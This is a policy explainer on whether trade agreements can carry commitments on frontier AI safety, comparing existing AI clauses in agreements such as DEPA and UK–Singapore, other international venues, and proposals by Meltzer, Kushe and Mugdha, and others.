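# Trade agreements as a venue for AI safety cooperation

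## What is a trade agreement, and what would AI safety cooperation need from one?

A trade agreement is a treaty in which two or more states open their markets to each other and accept common rules on how they treat foreign goods, services and companies. Since 2019 governments have also put clauses on artificial intelligence (AI) into these treaties. Some writers on AI policy want the treaties to include safety commitments too, meaning promises that would make the most capable AI systems less likely to cause very large-scale harm. The attraction is mostly legal, because trade agreements bind the states that join them and usually include a procedure for settling disputes, while most international texts on AI are declarations. But trade agreements are also commercial bargains, and negotiators designed their rules and procedures for tariffs and product standards, not for software that could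 help someone build a weapon.

### How a trade agreement works

A trade agreement is at its core an exchange of market access. One state might drop its tariff on another's cars, and the other might let the first state's banks open branches on its territory. Each member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) lists which service sectors it promises to open to foreign competition and how far, as Myanmar's Ministry of Commerce explains in *What is the World Trade Organization?* Exporters on each side profit from the other side's promises, so each government has something to lose if the agreement breaks down.

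A state that abolishes a tariff could still keep the same goods out with a licensing scheme or a safety test that only domestic firms can pass. Trade agreements therefore also contain rules about regulation, such as a duty to treat foreign products no worse than domestic ones. Trade law affects AI policy mainly through these rules. For example, a government may require developers to test an AI model for safety before they sell it, and a foreign company that has to comply may see that requirement as a trade barrier.

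Officials then have to maintain the agreement, which they do mostly in committees. WTO members must notify one another of the trade laws they have in force and the measures they adopt. Councils and committees follow up on those notifications, and every member undergoes a periodic review of its trade policies. If talks between two governments fail, the complaining government can ask a panel to rule. If the losing government does not comply, the winner may retaliate by withdrawing trade benefits, typically by raising tariffs on the loser's exports.

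The WTO is the broadest of these arrangements. It replaced a 1947 tariff agreement in 1995 and has 166 members, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the World Trade Organization?* Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department puts their share of world trade at over 95 per cent. The United States and China are both members. Members make new rules by consensus, and some of those rules have aims beyond commerce. In June 2022, for example, they adopted an agreement that restricts subsidies for fishing fleets, partly to protect fish stocks.

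A free trade agreement involves fewer states and usually goes further. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, in force since 2020, keeps most trade among its three parties free of tariffs and adds chapters on labour, the environment and digital trade. A digital economy agreement covers fewer subjects. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement in 2020 to cover matters such as electronic invoices, data flows and emerging technology. It is separate from any broader trade agreement and cuts no tariffs. That makes it quicker to adapt to a new subject like AI, but it also gives a party fewer trade benefits to withdraw if another party doesn't keep its commitments.

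### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, programming or operating a computer, whereas an older system might only sort photographs or recommend films. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm from frontier models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Three of the dangers it covers matter most here.

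One risk is that AI will help people make weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Another risk is cyberattack. In one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. The last risk is loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Their evidence stops before December 2025, so that judgement describes models about a year old. They also warn that the evidence is uneven, because investigators can study past cyberattacks, while much of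 the evidence on future capabilities comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, argue that a state cannot fully protect even its own population through domestic regulation alone, because people can use foreign AI products and the effects of misuse and accidents cross borders. Competition adds to the problem, since a government that expects strategic gains from AI has a reason to regulate it lightly. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report similar reasoning in the treaty proposals they reviewed. They add that checking whether states keep their promises will probably take several governments working together, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global.

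### Five tasks for safety cooperation

Ho and colleagues divide international work on advanced AI into eight functions. Four concern research, scientific consensus and access to the technology, and four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power. Penalties are not a separate function, although they are a large part of trade law's appeal. Five tasks are more useful for judging trade agreements: agreeing on standards, sharing information and incident reports, checking compliance, limiting dangerous development or release, and enforcing promises.

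**Agreeing standards** means settling on common methods and requirements, so that "we tested this model" means the same thing in Tokyo as in Ottawa. This is difficult because a model's score depends on how the tester phrases the questions and how much computing power the model may use to answer. In 2026 an international network of government AI institutes completed its first guidance on the problem. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, how to make results comparable, how to draw out a model's full abilities, and what records to keep.

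**Sharing information and incident reports** gives other governments and developers time to act. If a company finds that a simple trick strips the safeguards from its model, rival models may have the same weakness. An early warning would let their developers fix it before criminals find it. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* asks companies to share such information, including evaluation reports, dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to get around safeguards. The code also asks that this reporting protect intellectual property. These aims can conflict, because a useful warning may reveal how a model works.

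**Checking compliance** means finding out whether states and companies do what they promised. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and internal governance, and a network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits. An auditor might visit a data centre and confirm that a company used no more computing power to train a model than it declared. Testing the finished model is less conclusive. The UK institute wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe, and Bengio and colleagues found that models had since become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a test might miss a dangerous ability. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, though they think the great powers may share an interest in it.

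**Limiting dangerous development or release** would restrict companies the most. Many proposals base their rules on how much computation a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations of a computer chip. More computation tends to produce a more capable model, and inspectors can count the chips. The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on developers who use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare would begin regulating at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, and some would ban training above a higher threshold. Scholefield and colleagues propose letting the safety institutes pause the development of a model whose risks the institutes find unacceptable.

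Any such line would need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. A limit on releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, has to take effect before a developer publishes them, because nobody can recall them afterward. States can also control the inputs to AI development. Ho and colleagues give the example of US, Japanese and Dutch export controls, which restrict sales of certain AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

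**Enforcing promises** means penalising states that break them. If a state agreed to license every training run above a certain size and then let a favoured company skip the licence, the other parties might raise tariffs on that state's exports or stop selling it advanced chips. Such penalties work only if the agreement sets standards definite enough for someone to show that the state broke its promise, and if the other parties can check whether it did.

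### What the venues outside trade offer

Four other venues already do some of this work. As of late 2026 none of them has a treaty on AI in force.

| Venue | Who takes part | Does it bind states? | Tasks it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the European Union | No | Standards for testing; sharing of methods |
| G7 code of conduct | Organisations that volunteer | No | Standards; information and incident reports |
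| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories | Yes, once in force | General legal standards |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | No | Sharing of views and practice |

The network of institutes dates from November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name suits the network, which produces technical advice on how to measure models. Each government still decides alone whether to stop a model that does badly on those measurements.

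The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, addressed its code to the organisations that develop AI. Of the four venues, it comes closest to naming the full range of catastrophic risks. The code asks developers to test whether their models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, have offensive cyber abilities, or can copy themselves. All of this is voluntary. Companies can describe their practices through the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched in February 2025 and which drew 25 reports in its first round. Companies write these reports about themselves, so the reports help with sharing information but are a weak check on what companies do.

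Only the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has produced a treaty. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) obliges each party to adopt measures that keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, with entries up to June 2026, lists only one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026.

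The convention's scope is a bigger obstacle for frontier AI. It doesn't cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption covers most of the period in which the stricter proposals would have inspectors examine a model or pause its development.

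The United Nations includes the most countries and requires the least of them. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that meets for up to two days a year. Neither covers military AI, and each Dialogue ends with a summary by its two co-chairs. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The list does not include weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The second Dialogue,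 in New York in May 2027, may go a little further, since its co-chairs are to consult governments on common understandings about priorities.

None of these venues lets a state withdraw benefits from another that breaks its commitments. Trade agreements can allow this, and they already have committees, duties to notify new laws and, in the WTO, a membership that includes both leading AI powers. These features attract people who want binding commitments on AI. In the foreword to the WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala names rules and adjudication among the organisation's functions, but she considers its role as a forum for discussion and coordination particularly suited to AI. She adds that the global governance of AI "cannot be reduced to trade issues".

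## What do trade agreements say about AI, and do any mention catastrophic risk?

About one in fifty trade agreements contains an explicit provision on AI. Most of these provisions are short promises to cooperate, which governments wrote to help companies sell and use AI across borders. Several include the word "safe", but none signed before 2024 mentions catastrophic risk, as far as the treaty texts and published comparisons show. Surveys of more recent agreements list no commitments to test frontier models or report incidents.

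### How many agreements mention AI

Published counts of trade agreements that address AI range from five to 18, largely because researchers were looking for different things. Li and Tanita (2024), in *AI-Related Disciplines*, found five agreements with provisions specifically about AI. That was a little over 2 per cent of the 214 trade agreements with at least one digital provision in the November 2023 version of TAPED, a University of Lucerne database. Even this narrow count took some judgement. The UK–New Zealand free trade agreement has no article on AI alone, but Li and Tanita counted its article on emerging technologies, which the agreement defines to include AI.

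*Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025), published by Inter Press Service and written by three authors from the UN's Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP), counts 16 agreements as of January 2025. It uses a wider definition that includes agreements that mention AI only within a broader promise to cooperate. Fourteen of the 16 came from Asia-Pacific economies, and nine of those 14 had provisions specifically about AI. The wider definition explains much of the gap between five and 16. The rest comes from newer agreements and from borderline cases such as the UK–Australia agreement, which the ESCAP article treats as having a dedicated provision and Li and Tanita leave out. A figure of 18 for December 2025 would mean two additions in eleven months if it uses the ESCAP definition.

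Other published counts are not directly comparable. McMaster's *Why AI is the new frontier global trade must learn to cross* (October 2024) gives a total of six, but it counts only bilateral agreements and so excludes the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which had three founding members. Khorana and Mahate's *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space* (2026) examines 16 agreements, the same number as ESCAP, but scores them on rules about privacy, cross-border data flows, open government data, the location of computing facilities and domestic data infrastructure. These rules affect what data an AI developer may collect and where it may process them, but do not address whether the resulting model is dangerous. ESCAP also counts 16 digital trade agreements worldwide, according to Scoop's *Trade Momentum Slows As The Asia-Pacific Region Adjusts To Shifting Global Conditions*,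 but that count does not depend on whether the agreements mention AI.

Few trade agreements mention AI, though the exact share depends on how many agreements are counted. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025*, using TAPED, puts the share with explicit AI provisions at 2 per cent as of September 2025. The ESCAP paper gives 2.5 per cent, which implies a total of roughly 640 agreements. Khorana and Mahate report that only 375 are in force, and 16 agreements with AI provisions would be just over 4 per cent of those. By the WTO's figures, 38 per cent of agreements have provisions on data protection, 19 per cent on cybersecurity and 7 per cent on source code.

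### What the early clauses require

The China–Mauritius free trade agreement of 2019 was the first to mention AI, according to the ESCAP paper, but it had no clause devoted to the subject. Li and Tanita identify the DEPA, signed in June 2020, as the first enforceable agreement with such a clause and treat it as the foundation for those that followed.

The clause is Article 8.2, which Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Text of the DEPA* reproduces in full. In its opening paragraphs, the parties recognise that AI use is spreading and that frameworks for its "trusted, safe and responsible use" matter to the economy and to society. They "shall endeavour to promote" the adoption of such frameworks, and in adopting them they shall endeavour to consider internationally recognised principles, including explainability (people can find out why a system reached a particular decision), transparency,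 fairness and human-centred values.

Lawyers call this a best-endeavours clause, meaning a promise to try or to cooperate that doesn't commit a party to any verifiable result. A government could probably satisfy Article 8.2 by publishing a voluntary guide for companies. The DEPA contains a stricter duty on spam than on AI. Each party "shall adopt or maintain" measures against unsolicited commercial messages, and shall give people recourse against senders who break the rules.

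Australia and Singapore signed their digital economy agreement two months after the DEPA. According to Li and Tanita, the two governments undertake in Article 31 to "collaborate and promote" ethical frameworks for AI, whereas the DEPA's parties undertake only to promote them. The article also covers sharing research and industry practices, commercialising AI, and collaboration among researchers, universities and businesses. South Korea and Singapore later copied the article's opening sentence, on the benefits of AI, word for word.

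The longest of the early clauses is Article 8.61-R in the UK government's *UK Singapore Digital Economy Agreement* (2023), which the two countries signed in February 2022. They "shall endeavour, where appropriate" to develop AI frameworks that use a risk-based approach, meaning that stricter rules apply to riskier uses. They also agree to try to cooperate, for example by sharing experience of laws, enforcement and compliance, or by working on "unintended biases" and algorithmic transparency. The examples include joint "test-bedding", but this appears beside investment and commercialisation, so it most naturally means trying out new products in realistic conditions rather than testing whether a model can help make a weapon.

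The UK–New Zealand agreement, also signed in February 2022, is similar. Li and Tanita note that it draws attention to human diversity, so that new technologies do not carry hidden biases or deepen existing divides. It also refers to the OECD and to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a forum that Canada and France started. An ESCAP article for Inter Press Service places the UK–Australia agreement in the same small group because it also refers to a named international framework. Six of the nine agreements with dedicated AI provisions do not name any such framework.

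The Korea–Singapore agreement of November 2022 uses the shorter form again. Under Article 14.28, the parties "shall endeavour to" collaborate on governance frameworks through international forums, consider recognised principles, and share experience of regulation. This wording comes from a copy published by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry and marked as a draft. The clause on source code is much more definite. Neither government may demand a company's source code as a condition of selling software in its market, with exceptions for investigations and similar proceedings.

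| Agreement and article | Operative wording | Harms named | Action on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPA (June 2020), 8.2 | "shall endeavour to promote" | None | Promote governance frameworks; consider recognised principles |
| Australia–Singapore (August 2020), 31 | "collaborate and promote" | None | Work on frameworks; share practice; encourage commercialisation |
| UK–Singapore (February 2022), 8.61-R | "shall endeavour, where appropriate" | Unintended biases | Develop frameworks; exchange experience; cooperate on standards and research |
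| UK–New Zealand (February 2022), 15.19 | Best-endeavours wording | Unintended biases; wider social divides | Develop frameworks; cooperate on ethical use and standards |
| Korea–Singapore (November 2022), 14.28 | "shall endeavour to" | None | Work on frameworks in international forums; share experience |

Li and Tanita report that these five provisions are between 150 and 350 words long and describe the commitments as flexible and soft. The United States is not a party to any of the five agreements. Singapore is a party to four, which helps explain why so much of the wording recurs.

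### Is catastrophic risk in any of them?

The AI articles in the DEPA, the UK–Singapore agreement and the Korea–Singapore agreement do not mention weapons, attacks on computer systems or the loss of human control. The only harm that any of them names is "unintended biases". The principles they list imply a few others, such as decisions that nobody can explain, but these are harms to individuals, such as a person refused a loan by an algorithm.

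The evidence for the Australia–Singapore and UK–New Zealand agreements comes from Li and Tanita's comparison, which sorts the provisions into recognition of AI's importance, governance frameworks and cooperation. None of the more specific items within these categories concerns large-scale harm. The evidence on the UK–Australia and China–Mauritius agreements is thinner. The ESCAP paper says dedicated clauses usually recognize AI's benefits and cover ethical governance and cooperation on research and business, and it mentions no severe risk in any agreement. The claim that the early clauses leave out catastrophic risk is therefore well supported for five agreements and likely true for the other two.

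The cybersecurity articles of the same treaties come closer. In the DEPA, the parties recognise the importance of national teams that respond to computer security incidents, and of existing channels for dealing with intrusions and malicious code. The UK–Singapore agreement obliges each government to encourage companies to manage cyber risks and to detect, respond to and recover from attacks. An attack on a hospital network would fall within these articles whether a person or an AI agent carried it out. But the articles deal with defending networks, and do not require anyone to check, before a company releases a model, whether the model could carry out such an attack.

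The UK–Singapore text on cybersecurity also shows that negotiators can write specific provisions. It lists mutual recognition of a baseline security standard for consumer devices that connect to the internet, which would let a manufacturer show in one country that a doorbell camera met the standard and have the other country accept the result. The agreement contains nothing equivalent for AI models.

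### What "safe" means

None of the five agreements that Li and Tanita reviewed defines AI, and the three AI articles quoted above do not define "safe". Judging by the surrounding text, the phrase "trusted, safe and responsible" seems to describe a product that customers and regulators can rely on. In the DEPA, the parties want their frameworks to match internationally so that people and companies can adopt AI more easily across borders. In the Korea–Singapore agreement, the frameworks are to "help realise the benefits of AI". The UK–Singapore agreement also applies the phrase to lawtech (software for legal services), which is an unlikely source of catastrophic risk.

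This fits how trade officials usually discuss the subject. In *Trading with Intelligence*, the WTO secretariat distinguishes material risks, such as injury by a driverless car, from immaterial ones, such as loss of privacy. It mentions only in passing that some people call certain AI risks "existential".

The general wording could still be read more broadly. A treaty's words are usually given their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. In any ordinary sense of the words, a frontier model is AI, and one that helps a customer make a biological weapon is not safe. The DEPA's list of principles is also open-ended, because the word "including" comes before it. The parties could decide that the G7 code of conduct, which covers tests for weapons-related and offensive cyber abilities, is an internationally recognised guideline, and start work on it without amending the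 treaty.

The UK–Singapore agreement gives officials the most room to cooperate on AI safety. It refers to the safe "development and use" of AI, while the DEPA and the Korea–Singapore agreement refer only to use. This matters because some dangers could arise inside a developer's own systems, before anyone outside the company uses the model. The agreement also provides for exchanges about enforcement and compliance. British and Singaporean officials could reasonably rely on it to compare how they evaluate frontier models. However, the paragraph on cooperation covers AI only "with respect to digital trade", which may exclude a model that a company never sells.

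A broad reading of the DEPA's Article 8.2 would allow governments to work on catastrophic risk without obliging them to. A party that ignored frontier AI could cite its guidance on fairness or transparency as evidence that it had endeavoured to promote safe use, so it makes little practical difference that the agreement's dispute procedure covers the article.

### How far the dates explain the omission

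Timing may explain this. The seven early agreements date from 2019 to November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month. The first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom, was a year later. Negotiators in 2020 would have known AI mainly as software that screened job applicants, recommended products or recognised faces. Governments were then discussing bias and opaque decisions, so trade officials would have had little reason to propose a clause on models that copy themselves.

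The explanation is mostly convincing, but safety was already on the international agenda in a general form. The OECD's AI principles of 2019 include one on robustness, security and safety. The DEPA's list leaves this out, though it includes other qualities from the OECD principles: transparency, explainability, fairness and human-centred values. The omission suggests that the negotiators thought first of the qualities that make people willing to accept an automated decision, although it may mean little, since the list is open-ended and "safe" appears in the paragraph before it.

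If timing alone were the explanation, agreements from 2024 onward should look different, because by then governments had common language to borrow. In the Bletchley Declaration, they acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even "catastrophic" harm. Australia, Chile, China, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom all joined the declaration, and each is a party to at least one of the seven early agreements.

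### Agreements since 2024

The WTO's review of explicit AI provisions as of September 2025 is the broadest evidence on newer agreements. The provisions generally recognise the social and economic benefits of AI, and some mention its role in trade. Others provide for cooperation on policy frameworks that follow international standards, or for exchanges of information and experience. In a few agreements the parties commit to collaborate on research, development and investment. The review does not mention safety testing of frontier models, AI safety institutes, incident reports or severe risks. It summarises types of provision, so it could have missed a passing reference in a list of topics for cooperation. But it would probably have mentioned a firm duty to test models for dangerous abilities, because such a duty would be so different from the other clauses.

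The European Union does not appear to have changed this pattern, although Li and Tanita wrote that it was trying to carry the risk-based approach of its domestic AI law into regional agreements. Its Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore, signed in May 2025, has a conventional commercial objective, to "facilitate digital trade in goods and services", according to the text published by the Council of the EU. The WTO's review, from four months after the signing, gives no sign of a new kind of AI clause. The review is weaker evidence about the EU's agreement with South Korea and the Digital Economy Framework Agreement of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), because neither was in force at the time.

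The ASEAN agreement would extend common digital rules to countries with very different levels of regulation. OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* focuses mainly on how to spread the technology. Rules on data flows remain a bottleneck in Brunei, Indonesia and Viet Nam, while Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar lack data regulation that would help companies use and reuse data for AI. The OECD sees the agreement as an opportunity to remove some of these barriers. For a government in that position, an AI clause is chiefly a way to gain access to the technology. The ESCAP paper describes the agreement between Cambodia and the United Arab Emirates as a first step of this sort for a least developed country, but considers its AI provision to be at an early stage.

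Governments have been somewhat more willing to mention risk in the documents that accompany a treaty. Australia and Singapore agreed a new memorandum on AI in 2024, in connection with their digital economy agreement. The *Memorandum of understanding on cooperation on artificial intelligence between Australia and Singapore*, published by Australia's Department of Industry, states their desire to realise the benefits of AI and "minimise any risks". That wording is broad enough to cover frontier models, and both governments belong to the international network of AI institutes. The memorandum also shows how officials can update their cooperation without changing the trade clause. But the passage only states a purpose and names no particular risk.

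Drafts and recommendations for future agreements take a similar approach. The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC, 2025) recommended AI governance principles for the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, a large free trade agreement among mostly Pacific countries. It proposed standards on algorithmic transparency, ethical AI and risk-based regulation. It also suggested considering alignment with the Council of Europe's convention, although that treaty exempts national security. To prepare its *Model Digital Economy Agreement with Commentary* (2026), a template that governments can adapt, the Digital Cooperation Organization surveyed its members' rules on AI along with those on electronic payments, consumer protection and small businesses, treating AI as an ordinary subject of digital commerce.

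Japan is leading a project on AI clauses at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum from March 2026 to March 2027. Its co-sponsors include the United States and China, which are not party to most existing AI clauses. According to APEC's project summary, the project aims to provide ideas and evidence for possible provisions on AI adoption in future trade agreements.

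## What do advocates want trade agreements to do about AI risk?

Most advocates want governments to replace their promises to cooperate on AI with duties specific enough that another state could prove a breach. They would do this mainly by bringing outside standards, audits and reporting practices into trade agreements. Their proposals offer a lot on standards and information sharing, but none would limit the development of dangerous models, and only one comes from a group that works on catastrophic risk.

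### Turning voluntary standards into trade commitments

*Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models* (Meltzer 2023), a Brookings Institution report, contains the most detailed proposal and one of the earliest. It suggests that officials try out new forms of cooperation in the G7, the OECD and the US–EU Trade and Technology Council. Negotiators would then write the results into trade agreements, along with the work of technical bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

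His main example is the G7 code of conduct, published on 30 October 2023, shortly before his report. A trade agreement could refer to the code as the steps that all developers of large general-purpose models agree to take, and could make the code's provisions on information sharing and disclosure binding. The parties would also have to settle what companies report and in what form, or a disclosure in one country might mean little in another. Governments could spread the code further by writing it into their purchasing contracts.

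The G7 code is addressed to companies, however, and a trade agreement binds states, so each party would need a domestic law requiring developers to comply with the code. Meltzer does not say what such a law would contain. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, seems unlikely to pass one soon. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes this as a decision to stick to self-regulation. Meltzer would turn this kind of plan into a treaty duty, but the US government has just chosen voluntary commitments at home and has little reason to accept binding ones through a trade agreement.

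Meltzer also wants free trade agreements and digital economy agreements to extend a WTO duty on goods to AI services. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), members must base their technical regulations on international standards and justify any departure. Technical regulations are mandatory rules on a product's characteristics or on how a company makes it. The TBT Agreement covers only goods, such as a robot with AI inside it, but most customers use a frontier model over the internet, as a service. Under Meltzer's proposal, if a government followed the international standard for an AI service, a panel would presume that its rule was consistent with the trade agreement. A government that departed from the standard would have to give reasons and let outsiders comment.

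How much this would help safety depends on the standards. A demanding international method for testing whether a model can help make weapons would spread to countries that had no method of their own. But some existing standards cover how a company manages itself, such as Meltzer's example of ISO/IEC 23894, on how organisations handle AI risk. A company could meet that standard by following its own procedures, and the EU might still not know whether its system threatens people's fundamental rights. Meltzer therefore expects that European standards bodies may reject some international standards as unfit for purpose. A government worried about biological weapons could raise the same objection. Until better standards exist, the duty would mostly give that government more to explain.

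Meltzer borrows his approach to risk assessment from the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. That agreement lets a government decide how much risk to tolerate, but the government must base its measures on a risk assessment and restrict trade no more than its chosen level of protection requires. An AI version would oblige each party to specify the harms it fears, assess them, and explain any rule stricter than its own risk tolerance calls for. He suggests a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as a common tool. The duty would fall only on governments that regulate, so one that ignored a dangerous model would not have to assess or explain anything. In past food disputes, exporting countries have used the food agreement's duty to challenge bans they thought lacked evidence.

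The proposal on audits comes closest to frontier safety. The EU's AI Act requires outside bodies to examine some high-risk systems before sale, a form of conformity assessment (testing, inspection or certification against a rule). If every country demanded its own examination, developers would have to repeat the same work. Meltzer wants mutual recognition, so that one party accepts audit reports from another. The parties would first have to agree on who may act as an auditor and what a report must contain. He expects audits to need several layers, covering the developer's governance, the model and its data, and later the products that other companies build on it. Such an agreement could give governments a shared definition of an adequate test, but if made too early, it could do harm by committing the parties to accept one another's weak audits.

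Li and Tanita make similar recommendations but would add other features of the TBT Agreement, including notification of new AI rules, consultation and dispute settlement. They give algorithmic bias as an example of a dispute that could be settled this way. They are more open than Meltzer about the drawbacks, warning that trade agreements often put economic interests first, which may weaken rules on privacy, bias and accountability.

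### What Meltzer leaves out

Meltzer's table of proposed commitments covers six groups of risk: discrimination and toxic language, security and privacy, misinformation, results that nobody can explain, the difficulty of measuring risk and assigning responsibility, and copyright infringement. He uses "security" narrowly, giving as examples a model that explains how to build a bomb or commit fraud, criminals who use a model to write convincing scam emails, and leaks of personal information.

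He explicitly leaves out alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match those of people, especially for systems more capable than humans. He also leaves out national security uses of AI and the related cybersecurity problems. He writes that other forums are discussing these subjects, and he appears to include trade agreements among the venues that "may not be well suited" to them, though the punctuation of the sentence leaves some doubt. His report therefore gives little direct support to anyone who wants trade agreements to deal with loss of control over AI.

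Trade agreements could still address some catastrophic risks through the G7 code, which includes tests for dangerous abilities. An agreement that made the whole code binding would make those tests binding too, but Meltzer proposes this specifically for the parts on sharing and disclosing information. A developer might then have to report that its model could help someone make a pathogen, but still be free to release the model.

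His choice of venues also limits who would take part. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the Trade and Technology Council, and Meltzer calls its involvement in AI governance important but beyond the scope of his paper. China belongs to the WTO, but he thinks the WTO is unlikely to build the cooperation needed, because it struggles with new trade issues and governments are competing over AI. His plan would mainly bring together the United States and its allies. In 2023 those countries had much of the world's computing power and AI talent, so common rules among them would have covered many leading developers, but no Chinese developers.

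### Committees, audit logs and a duty to regulate

In *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, the lawyers Kushe and Mugdha (2025) argue that free trade agreements are the only viable way to harmonise AI regulation. They consider a global treaty improbable because the United States, the EU and China regulate AI on different premises, and they note that a single WTO member can block an agreement that others want to make among themselves. Their conclusion is too strong, since the Council of Europe has at least produced an AI treaty. The three powers would also bring the same disagreement to any trade negotiation. The argument works better for smaller states, which can sign bilateral agreements without waiting for the large ones.

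Their ideas about institutions are more useful. An agreement would define terms such as "foundational model" and "high-risk AI system" in an annex, which a joint committee could amend without reopening the treaty. A standing Committee on AI and Digital Trust would update the technical annexes, interpret the AI provisions and carry out joint audits where necessary. Each "shall endeavour" clause would have a timetable for becoming binding. Under the DEPA, for example, the parties might have three years to promote safety frameworks voluntarily before each was required to have one. Some governments would presumably refuse a duty that takes effect automatically, but others might accept it more easily than one that applies at once.

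Kushe and Mugdha also want regulators to see more of how AI systems behave. They point out that existing source code clauses do not mention model weights or safety documents. For high-risk systems, they would require cross-border access to audit logs, which record what a system did and when, and to summaries of its behaviour. A regulator could then investigate a harmful decision even if the model ran in another country. Governments would also have to notify one another of AI safety incidents, systemic model failures, and algorithmic risks that may cross borders. Kushe and Mugdha do not define an incident or set a deadline.

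Much of the rest of their list is meant to spread AI, including fair access to computing power, jointly funded national models, simpler customs procedures for hardware and tax exemptions for some data centres. One item could hinder safety policy. It would require a party planning an export control on AI chips to warn the other parties in advance, unless national security made the matter urgent. Buyers who learned of the warning could stockpile chips before the control took effect.

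A week later, Global Shield Australia, a non-profit that works on global catastrophic risk, sent its own proposals to the Australian government, which was reviewing the country's free trade agreements with Southeast Asia. Its *Submission to the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade’s* (2025) asks that the agreements recognise the significant risk of harm from advanced AI. It suggests drawing on texts such as the 2024 Seoul Declaration, and quotes the declaration's passages on models that help people make chemical or biological weapons and on models that evade human oversight.

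Recognition alone would change little, so the group also wants a binding duty for each party to maintain a legal framework for the safety and security of high-risk AI, as Australia and the United Kingdom must already do for personal information. Each government would write its own rules, because AI develops too fast for a treaty to fix the details. Another clause, modeled on the environment chapter in the Australia–UK agreement, would bar the parties from weakening their AI laws to attract trade or investment. The group also wants source code clauses to let regulators demand access to models for testing.

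The duty to have a law would be the easiest of these ideas to enforce. A country with no law on high-risk AI would clearly be in breach, though one with a weak law might not be. The ban on weakening laws would be harder to apply, because the complaining government would have to show why the other government acted. Global Shield Australia considers Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam the most likely partners. None of them is home to a leading frontier developer, so their laws would mostly affect models that foreign companies sell there.

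### Support from public bodies

*How can governments tap on trade agreements to drive AI safety*, by Sutthivana, Anukoonwattaka and Duval of ESCAP, the UN's Asia-Pacific commission, argues that trade agreements can address AI sooner than the WTO can. They call the WTO the logical forum but say its slow progress has made countries look to trade agreements for more immediate solutions. They concede that few countries take part and that the AI provisions are limited in scope and enforceability. They mostly propose practical help for developing countries, such as a searchable database of more than 500 agreement texts and an index for comparing digital trade rules. Despite the title, they propose no clause on frontier safety. Their argument about speed leaves open whether trade agreements can deal with severe risks.

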